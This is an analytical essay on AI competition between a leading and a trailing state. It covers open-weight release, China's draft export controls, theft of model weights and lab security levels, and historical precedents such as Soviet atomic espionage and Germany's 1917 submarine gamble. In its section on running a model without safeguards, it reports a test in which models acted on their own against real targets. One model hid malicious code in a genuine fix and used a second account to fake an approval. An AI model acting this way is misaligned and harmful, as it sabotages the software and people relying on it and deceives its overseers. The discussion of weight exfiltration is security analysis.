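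Criminals can also use the released model. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A company that sells access to a model can close a hacker's account, but it cannot stop the hacker from running a downloaded copy, even if it withdraws the release. The victims could include the trailing state's own companies and public services.

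### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding the weights also does harm, because it keeps the AI model from people who would use it for protection. Commey's model, which treats the search for a substitute as a race between several routes, was designed to compare these effects. It distinguishes between sophisticated attackers (such as foreign intelligence agencies), opportunistic attackers (such as ordinary criminals) and the many organisations that defend computer systems.

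In the standard settings, Commey assumes that a sophisticated attacker who is denied a model finds an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and a defender after about 1.43 years. The gap reflects the idea that a spy agency can steal or distil a model, while a small company maintaining its own software usually cannot. If these values are right, withholding the model delays defenders more than the most capable attackers.

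An immediate release gives everyone the model now. How much it adds for any group at a later date depends on how likely that group was to have found a substitute by then:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, t is time in years, and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. The rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If q is 1, then after one year release adds 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the model, so their λ is close to 0 and release adds nearly 1.

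Whether release does more good than harm then depends on how much damage opportunistic attackers would do. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when a defender has it as it causes when a sophisticated attacker has it. Defenders gain 0.11 more than sophisticated attackers after one year. If a unit causes more than about 0.11 units of harm when opportunists have it, release makes security worse, even before considering that it can't be reversed. The wider benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition, could still justify release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

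One of these policies gives selected defenders the AI model first and publishes it later. It helps only if the defenders have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take six months on average and the release comes after exactly six months, they have a 52 percent chance of being ready in time under the modeling assumptions. A shorter wait would reduce that chance.

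Commey adds up the benefits and harms to society, whereas a trailing state mostly cares about its own position. Its most important sophisticated rival is the leader, which already has a better model and so gains little ability to attack from an open release. Criminals whom neither state controls gain the most. Open release therefore does little to change either state's military position, but it quickly spreads dangerous abilities among everyone else.

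### Company decisions and state policy

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that openness won them trust, users around the world and brand recognition, at the expense of revenue. Openness also helped them learn from each other. In 2024 the government organised a shared collection of open models, which The Diplomat described as part of the effort to catch up.

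Alibaba's decisions look even more like ordinary business. Jordamøn dates the company's move away from openness to September 2025, when it released Qwen3-Max without weights. Since then, Alibaba has generally offered smaller models free and charged for its best ones, while aiming for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, followed this pattern in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing strong models after Alibaba began withholding its best ones. The companies would probably have moved together if the government had been directing these choices.

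The government has since supported openness. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping called for China to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". That same week in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is meant to spread Chinese AI abroad. Most plausibly, companies began releasing open models for their own reasons, and the government later found a diplomatic use for them.

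The government has also begun to prepare limits. Transpacifica discusses a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. As ChinaTalk describes the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

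- Its training used at least 10^26 calculations. No Chinese model had reached that by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger security, the economy or social stability.

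China's draft AI export rules make generous exceptions for open release. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI, which companies should receive almost as soon as they apply. Companies would need no licence for models that are already public, or if they only sold foreigners access to a restricted model over the internet. A Chinese company would thus face less paperwork if it kept its best model closed and sold access to it than if it released the model openly. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is letting open models flow while showing that it could stop them.

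These licences are not yet in force. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the range of activities covered is still unsettled. ChinaTalk sees a risk that companies will rush out large models before the final rules arrive. A measure partly intended to prevent misuse could therefore lead to less careful releases.

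Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before releasing them, and that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. The draft would also ban exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. The government seems to want Chinese models to spread without helping hackers, which may become harder as the models improve.

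### Whether release makes second place more acceptable

Open release can make a trailing state less inclined to gamble only if it makes second place more valuable. It doesn't change the state's own capability, so any gain must come from weakening the leader or winning influence abroad. Anthropic's revenue has so far grown quickly despite open models, and a state gains limited influence from models that others can copy and keep.

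In the worked comparison, recklessness was better than steady work when second place was worth less than about 0.26, and open release added 0.05 to the value of second place. A state can publish its models and still develop the next ones recklessly, so release would change its choice only if second place was worth between about 0.21 and 0.26 to begin with. A state that valued second place less than that would publish its models and still be reckless, and one that valued it more would not have been reckless in the first place.

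How much open release helps China also depends on what its government fears. If it mainly fears that American companies will dominate the world market, or that Washington will decide which countries get advanced AI, then widespread use of Chinese models offers some protection. Other countries can refuse American terms if they already have a nearly equal model, and China keeps customers and partners it would otherwise lose. If the government fears that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, open release does very little. The danger would come from a system the leader kept inside its laboratories, and a free copy of an older, weaker model would not help anyone resist it.

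A trailing state that publishes its models to weaken the leader might push it towards the kind of breakthrough that would make second place worthless. A few days after Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence confirms this. Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful competitors. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to fall behind its rivals if this fails. Those rivals are mainly American, so Chinese releases are at most one source of the pressure to make that breakthrough.

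## Theft of model weights

A trailing state can't distil a system that the leader keeps inside its laboratories, but it could obtain the system itself by stealing the weights. States have stolen rivals' most important technology before, as the Soviet Union did with the American atomic bomb, but no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known.

### What the thief gets

Anthropic has at least one model that outsiders could get only by stealing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to invited customers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026),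 calls the difference a big jump, though a broader index puts Model 2 only about a month of progress ahead.

Running the weights also lets a thief see the model's hidden reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers, which the answers alone don't reveal. The thief can use both to train a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

Theft also gets around the leader's defences against distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for security readers, describes one such defence, which Anthropic uses on its Fable 5 model. A small model shortens and rewrites the notes Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, so customers never see the originals, but a thief with the weights could. When Anthropic trained other models on transcripts to test its defences, those models gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills, while the results for biology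 were mixed.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the leader cannot stop the thief from using them. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of learning about it. If they had copied the weights, they could still be using the model.

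A stolen model could be valuable even to a state that never catches up. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software capable of breaking some of the encryption that protects banks, communications and national security information. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the officials did not consider the risk immediate and widespread. A spy agency with a model that could do this might read other governments' secrets.

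### What the thief still lacks

Running one copy of a model takes few chips. The weights of Moonshot's K3 fill about 1.4 terabytes, so ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each could just hold them. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as AI researchers, takes far more chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked comments in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Stealing a frontier model's weights would spare DeepSeek that training run, but it could still run far fewer copies than the leader.

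A thief can learn from the weights how a model is built, but not what data or methods produced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls such know-how "algorithmic insights" and identifies 44 ways to steal it. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, as RAND points out, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to give one away. A state that wanted both the model and the ability to build its successor would probably need to steal from people as well as computers.

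A stolen model also goes out of date. In the earlier example, a state that relied on distillation was seven months behind the leader's best internal system. Suppose a state instead steals a model as soon as its training ends and has it running a month later. It is then only one month behind, but without further progress it falls another month behind every month. After six months it is seven months behind, as far as it would have been with distillation. To stay closer, it would have to keep stealing new models or use the stolen one to speed up its own research.

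### How well companies protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual standard for judging security. It identifies 38 methods of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Level 3 should stop most criminals, level 4 is meant to stop attacks by capable states, and level 5 is meant to stop the most advanced of those attacks.

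According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could yet stop either group.

The Financial Times later similarly placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah notes that this rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3, and Anthropic's own account of its defences is consistent with that. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former senior National Security Agency official, said the companies could do "a lot more"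 and should be required to.

A low rating isn't enough to determine how likely a theft is, because that also depends on how much effort a state puts in and on particular defences that may be better than the overall rating. One of Anthropic's ten main controls limits how fast data can leave its systems, which helps because weights are so large. Copying 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours at a gigabit per second, but about 130 days at a megabit per second. Other controls require two people to approve access to the weights and allow only approved programs to run. Anthropic withholds caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

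Stronger protection could slow the leader down, according to Rosen, because the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near the models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes level 5 facilities for running finished models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. It accepts limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be harder to live with in a laboratory where researchers change their models every day.

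Anthropic expects protecting weights to become harder. Its models run in a growing number of data centres with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies can improve their defences. Blocking other ways to copy a model also makes stealing it more attractive. Commey's model of competing routes leaves this out because it holds the chance of success on each route fixed. In the earlier example, a state that lost access to distillation had to wait three years on average for theft to succeed. If moving its distillation staff and money to theft raised the rate of success from one third to one half per year, the average wait would fall to two years.

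### The known cases

In the clearest public case of AI espionage for China's benefit, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. As far as the public account shows, the case did not involve model weights.

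The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While working at Google, Ding had secretly become involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he was founding. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Justice Department says Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, and he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits talent. The department does not say that the government directed the theft. His case is therefore better evidence that an insider can take valuable secrets for almost a year than that China has a campaign to steal models. The secrets he took concerned how to build and run the computers, which a state would still need to do after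 stealing a model's weights.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* cites a September 2026 report in which Google's threat intelligence group described model weights as a valuable target for espionage and extortion. That description doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights, and the American accusations against Chinese AI companies that CNN describes concern distillation rather than the theft of weights.

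The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A spy agency that succeeded would hide the theft, and a victim that did notice might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Even though Ding stored the files in his employer's cloud, about 22 months passed between his first thefts and his indictment in March 2024. If someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state had stolen a leading model, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would become public within a year, a year without a public case should lower their estimate only to about 26 percent.

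Chinese companies' conduct is slightly better evidence against theft. They have apparently used tens of thousands of false accounts to copy American models, which would make less sense if they already had the weights. But a spy agency might not share stolen weights with companies, so this is mainly evidence that the companies themselves don't have them.

### Running a model without its safeguards

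A stolen model keeps the behavior it learned in training, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, until the thief trains it away. In that respect it may be safer at first than a distilled copy, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely to keep such safeguards. But some of a company's most important protections are programs separate from the weights, which block dangerous requests and monitor what the model does. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more extensive blocking, so a thief who took Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

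AISI has tested what models do with these protections off. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, models acted on their own against real targets, taking 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source program, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

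A careful thief could keep a stolen model on an isolated network and build its own monitoring. But the thief would have little experience of how the model behaved, and a state that stole the model because it was losing the race would have reason to use it quickly.

### Whether stealable leads discourage racing

A leader that expects to lose its models to thieves has less reason to hurry to build them. Suppose the money and added danger of a sprint amount to a loss of 0.4 for the leader, and the sprint brings an advantage worth 1, or nothing if the laggard steals the model. The sprint is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if the chance of theft is 20 percent, but 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 if the chance is 70 percent, in which case the leader does better to go slowly. The laggard also has less reason to gamble if it expects to be able to steal whatever the leader builds. Katzke and Futerman argue along these lines,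 and *Against racing to AGI* also counts weight theft among the obstacles to a large lead.

Theft could also calm a race by showing the trailing state what the leader has. Without a copy to test, a government may assume the worst about its rival's capabilities. But the leader may still have something better than the stolen model. And in Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, the risk of disaster rose when both sides knew each other's capabilities.

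The argument that theft discourages racing works only if the laggard can keep stealing the leader's models until the end of the race. If the laggard steals an early model and the leader then secures its later ones, winning is worth as much as before and the laggard is closer to the leader.

Suppose the leader has a model that can do most AI research. Turning it into a system that brings a decisive advantage would take the leader five months at full speed, or ten with careful testing. The laggard has a quarter as many chips for the project, so the same work would take it about 20 months at full speed. The leader is unsure of that estimate and fears it could take only seven. If the laggard first had to spend a year building the starting model, the leader could take its ten months and still finish first, even if the laggard then needed only seven. If the laggard has stolen the model, it might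 finish three months before a careful leader.

A larger advantage in chips would give the leader more time. If the leader had 16 times as many chips, which is 80,000 Hours' estimate for the two countries as a whole, the laggard would need 80 months from the same starting point. Even if the laggard needed only a third of that, about 27 months, a leader that took ten months would finish well before it.

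The leader might hurry even if nobody had stolen anything, because it could not be sure its weights were safe. The most dangerous sequence is therefore weak security early and strong security late. This sequence is plausible because the companies' defences are weak by state standards now, and a government would be more likely to intervene after a theft or once a model became obviously dangerous.

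### When theft replaces recklessness and when it feeds it

In the worked comparison, stolen weights could make recklessness either less or more attractive, depending on how much it then added to the chance of winning. The same formulas give the runner-up value above which careful development is the better choice:

| The laggard's position | Careful development is better if second place is worth more than |
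|---|---|
| No stolen weights | 0.26 |
| Stolen weights; recklessness still adds 20 points | 0.16 |
| Stolen weights; recklessness raises the chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.43 |

In the second case, theft makes some states more careful. A state that values second place at 0.2 would be reckless without the stolen model. With the model, it is careful because it already has a reasonable chance of winning, which a catastrophe would destroy. In the third case, theft makes some states more reckless. A state that values second place at 0.35 would be careful without the stolen model, but with it has so much to gain from rushing that it cuts safety.

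A stolen model could also make second place more valuable by helping the state defend itself or sell AI services. If it added 0.1 to that value, as copying did in the worked comparison, careful development would be better for any state that had previously valued second place above about 0.06 in the second case, or 0.33 in the third.

Which case is more realistic depends mostly on whether the stolen model can help build a stronger one and whether the thief has enough chips to use it that way. A company in DeepSeek's position, with less than a tenth of the chips it wants, would struggle to use a stolen model to build a series of successors quickly, but a government that pooled the country's chips in a single project might be able to.

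If the theft fails, the state is back in the first case, and the leader may have noticed the attempt and tightened its security.

A state that stole a model would face a different kind of time pressure. In the earlier example, the theft brought the state within a month of the leader, but the benefit was gone after six months. Those months might be the best chance of winning it would ever have, and careful testing would use up some of them. A government that saw no value in second place could be most tempted to cut its safety tests just after the theft, even though the theft was supposed to give it time for them.

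## How trailing states chose in earlier contests

By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed plan of the American atomic bomb, but it did not use the time this saved to work more carefully. Two decades later it copied American computers, with much less success. Germany took two large gambles in the First World War, and other governments attacked nuclear programmes or considered doing so. In most of these cases, documents or later research show which options the leaders considered and why they made their choices.

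### A stolen bomb design

During the war, Soviet intelligence learned that an atomic bomb was feasible from a copy of the MAUD report, a secret British study. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear research. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project.

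Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, received the stolen information but could not share it with his colleagues. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings, and the physicists investigated them independently. Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency, even just before the first American test. A KGB officer later attributed this to Beria's distrust of the intelligence.

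Hiroshima led Stalin to put Beria in charge of the project and give it unlimited priority. The most valuable intelligence arrived at about the same time. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* recounts that in September 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, reported how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The detailed plan of the plutonium bomb reached Beria the next month.

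Beria then insisted on an exact copy of the American bomb, rather than a lighter, better design by his own scientists, because the American design had already worked. The Soviet Union tested the copy on 29 August 1949. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives these details and reports a joke among Soviet physicists that the men who would have been shot after a failure became Heroes of Socialist Labour after the success. People in that position resemble the president who faces execution if his last offensive fails. Although they were behind in a race, they had good reason to choose the design least likely to fail.

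MiGFlug estimates that the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years and describes this as the consensus of historians and Russian physicists. The saving was modest because, even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. The stolen design also did not make the project safe. Beria used prison labour, and from 1949 the plutonium plant in the Urals released radioactive waste into a river that supplied villages downstream. The Soviet government both stole the design and cut safety, as the thief in the worked comparison did when second place was worth nothing.

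### A cloned family of computers

The Soviet Union was much further behind in computers. In the 1960s Mstislav Keldysh, the president of its Academy of Sciences, reported that it trailed the United States by a factor of 22 in the number of computers produced and 65 in their power. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) cites his figures from the archives. Soviet computers also could not run each other's programs, whereas IBM's System/360 was a family of small and large machines that shared software.

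The government wanted a similar family, which it named Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin led the pilot project in 1967, and he describes the alternatives in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*:

- *A Soviet design.* The institute first put in charge of Ryad doubted that compatible families were a good idea. The Soviet computers closest to such a family came from an institute in Penza, which was too busy producing them to take on more.
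- *Cooperation with France.* President de Gaulle's independent foreign policy made this politically attractive, but the French side never produced a workable proposal.
- *A British or German licence.* ICL and Siemens sold similar systems for less than IBM. The Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time, and political disputes made trade with the West unreliable.
- *An unlicensed copy of System/360.* An American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market, but Soviet bookshops sold translations of its manuals.

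The government settled on IBM's design at the end of 1969. Levin stresses that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write the operating system and other basic programs that such a family of computers needed, and a machine that closely copied IBM's structure could run IBM's programs. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) considered avoiding risk an even more important motive, because IBM and other Western companies had already built successful products on the same design. Beria had chosen the American bomb design for a similar reason.

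Many historians date the decline of Soviet computer design to a secret decree of 30 December 1967. Bodrova and colleagues dispute this after reading the full text, which became available in 2025. The decree ordered more machines of Soviet design as well as copies of IBM machines, and the plans for 1968 to 1975 called for 24,300 computers and 40 new factories. But by June 1969 a senior party official was reporting that funding had fallen to little more than a third of what the government had promised. Bodrova and colleagues still think that copying led to the gradual decline of Soviet designs, so they mainly correct the account of what the government intended.

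The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, seven or eight years after System/360. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviets would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of around 15 years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found American leads ranging from three years in internal memory to more than ten in advanced magnetic storage. It expected the gap to grow, though only slightly in most areas.

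### Whether copying caused the lag

*Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis (Cappiello, 2010), argues that copying left Soviet progress dependent on Western inventions, because some of the country's best scientists had to abandon original work and take Western machines apart. It quotes Mikhail Sulim, the official who had overseen the project, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Levin, who had a large part in the choice to copy IBM, defends it. He points out that the European companies the Soviet Union might have copied instead later fell further behind IBM.

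Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) show in *How IBM Won* that Soviet leaders turned to IBM's design because earlier measures had failed and the gap was already growing. This is evidence against blaming copying for the whole lag. They add that the leaders ignored other options that scientists proposed, so nobody can tell how well those would have worked.

The CIA's 1985 assessment lists many causes, but copying is not one of them. Central planners reacted slowly to design changes, secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, managers had little reason to risk new technology, and customers got poor support. These problems would have held back original designs too.

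The Soviet Union struggled to make one type of computer memory even after buying a complete factory for it, with detailed documentation, from a Japanese company. The factory, in Yerevan, could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The Japanese company had stopped making that type of memory in the year it handed over the factory.

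Copying therefore probably did not create the Soviet lag, but it may have made the lag harder to overcome. Once thousands of customers had programs written for IBM's design, the next Soviet computer had to be compatible with it too. Soviet developers had to wait to see what IBM did, and they had fewer original designs to fall back on.

### Why the bomb was easier to copy

The Soviet Union needed only a few working bombs to change the military balance, and later American improvements did not make them useless. Copied computers, by contrast, were out of date by the time they reached customers, because the technology kept improving. If copying each new machine takes seven years, the copier stays seven years behind, even if its copies are perfect. If performance doubles every two years, the copier's newest machine has about one-eleventh the performance of the leader's. To close the gap, the copier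 has to copy faster or improve on what it has copied.

Soviet physicists went further. They had designed an improved bomb of their own before they tested the American design, and they tested the improved one in 1951. The bomb project also had everything the state could give it, while the computer programme lost most of its promised money within two years. And a government can build a few bombs by hand, but computers do little for its economy until it has thousands of reliable ones, with software and repair services.

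AI models also go out of date quickly, but a stolen model is an exact copy, so a poor supply of metals can't make it worse than the original. If one AI system gave its owner lasting protection, as the bomb did, a single theft might be enough. Otherwise, a state that relied on theft would be more like the Soviet computer industry, especially if it could not make good chips.

### Germany's submarine campaign of 1917

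In the winter of 1916–17, Germany's leaders faced problems that theft could not solve. Britain's navy was blockading the country, and a long war favoured the Allies, who had more men and supplies. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, proposed that submarines sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. He set out his reasoning in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916), a secret memorandum dated 22 December.

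He estimated that ships totalling about 10.75 million tons supplied Britain, of which about 3 million were neutral. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear would keep away two fifths of the neutral ships. After five months Britain would have lost

5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 million tons

or 39 percent of its supply. Holtzendorff promised that this would force Britain to ask for peace. A poor world harvest made the moment unusually favourable, but only until the next harvest in August, so the campaign had to begin by 1 February.

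He also considered keeping the existing limits on submarine attacks. Under those limits, he expected submarines to sink about 400,000 tons a month, or 18 percent of Britain's supply over five months, without causing the panic he thought essential. He thought continuing the war without a decisive blow would exhaust all sides, which would be disastrous for Germany. He accepted that his plan might bring the United States into the war and wrote that Germany should do everything to avoid this. But he thought America could do little in time, because it lacked the ships to carry large numbers of troops to Europe, and he concluded that "no other choice remains to us".

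Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, Germany's civilian leader, had doubts, but he gave in to the army's commanders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, at a meeting on 9 January (Sass, 2017, *Germany's Fateful Gamble*). Germany had earlier abandoned a similar campaign after American protests. This time the government notified Washington on 31 January and began the campaign the next day, according to the introduction to *Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg's Speech to the Reichstag Regarding Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Bethmann-Hollweg, 1917). Holtzendorff had asked for such short notice so that nobody would have time to negotiate.

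The United States declared war in April. Britain put its merchant ships into convoys, rationed food and did not ask for peace. Holtzendorff's plan was not absurd, since *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* quotes an account in which the danger of an Allied collapse in 1918 had begun to look imminent. Its main weakness was assuming that Britain could not adapt. He had argued, for example, that the British lacked the officials and discipline for rationing.

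Goemans and Fey use this decision as their example of a losing government that gambles, and much of Holtzendorff's memorandum fits that description. He thought the safe course would lead to defeat, so he considered the risk of war with America worth taking. But he presented his plan as guaranteed to succeed, not as a long shot. A government that believed him might have approved the plan even if it had not been desperate, so we can't tell from this case whether desperation or false confidence led to the decision. The two may go together, because people who see only one way to avoid defeat have a strong motive to believe it will work. An AI laboratory that had fallen behind might likewise persuade itself that it could cut safety tests without much danger.

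### The spring offensive of 1918

A year later Germany gambled again. Russia had left the war, so Germany could move troops to France, but American soldiers were beginning to arrive there for the Allies. Germany could have stayed on the defensive and offered concessions, such as giving up Belgium, to get a compromise peace. Ludendorff instead attacked before the Americans arrived in strength. The offensive began on 21 March 1918 and gained more ground than either side had taken in the west for years, but it did not break the Allied armies. Germany lost soldiers it could not replace and asked for an armistice in October.

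Germany's failed submarine campaign helped bring about the second gamble, because it had drawn the Americans into the war and Ludendorff now had to win before they arrived. In Liu's model of a race, a competitor whose gamble fails can quit without losing anything more. But Germany's failed gamble left it with less time and a stronger enemy, which made another gamble look more attractive. A trailing AI state could end up in the same position if a reckless project failed and also prompted the leader to speed up.

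### American plans to attack China's nuclear sites

When states attacked nuclear programmes, or considered doing so, the stronger or already armed side was targeting a state that was catching up. These cases are therefore weak precedents for a laggard attacking a leader, though they provide some evidence of what attacks on a rival's programme achieve.

In the early 1960s the United States had a huge nuclear arsenal and China was close to its first bomb. President Kennedy and his advisers considered air strikes and covert raids, and his officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive's summary (2001) of research by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) adds a diary entry in which Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission,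 described a White House meeting in June 1963 and mentioned the idea of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites.

The planning continued under President Johnson. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons, and that the CIA planned covert action against China's test site. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help stop China, but the Soviets were not interested.

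The State Department opposed an attack. In a study described in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), it argued that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not change the basic imbalance between the two countries. It expected China to continue testing its neighbours' defences and supporting revolutions, so the United States could keep its existing policies. The department also thought China would use a bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory. Johnson did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

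The State Department argued that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. A trailing state convinced that the leading state was about to gain a decisive advantage could not reassure itself this way. It would also face a more dangerous opponent. The United States decided against attacking China in 1964 even though China could not have retaliated against American cities.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

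In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building with French help. Israel, which most experts believe already had nuclear weapons, feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. Israel had first tried diplomacy but failed to get France to withdraw.

Historians disagree about how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the strike forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work. Other scholars doubt that the reactor could have produced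 much plutonium for weapons, in which case the strike caused little delay.

An attack can therefore cause real damage and still lead the target to build a weapon sooner. Suppose a state needs ten years to build a weapon at its current pace, and an attack adds five years of work at that pace. If the state responds by doubling its effort, it finishes in seven and a half years. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A trailing state that bombed the leading state's data centres might likewise turn a commercial project into a secret, government-funded one.

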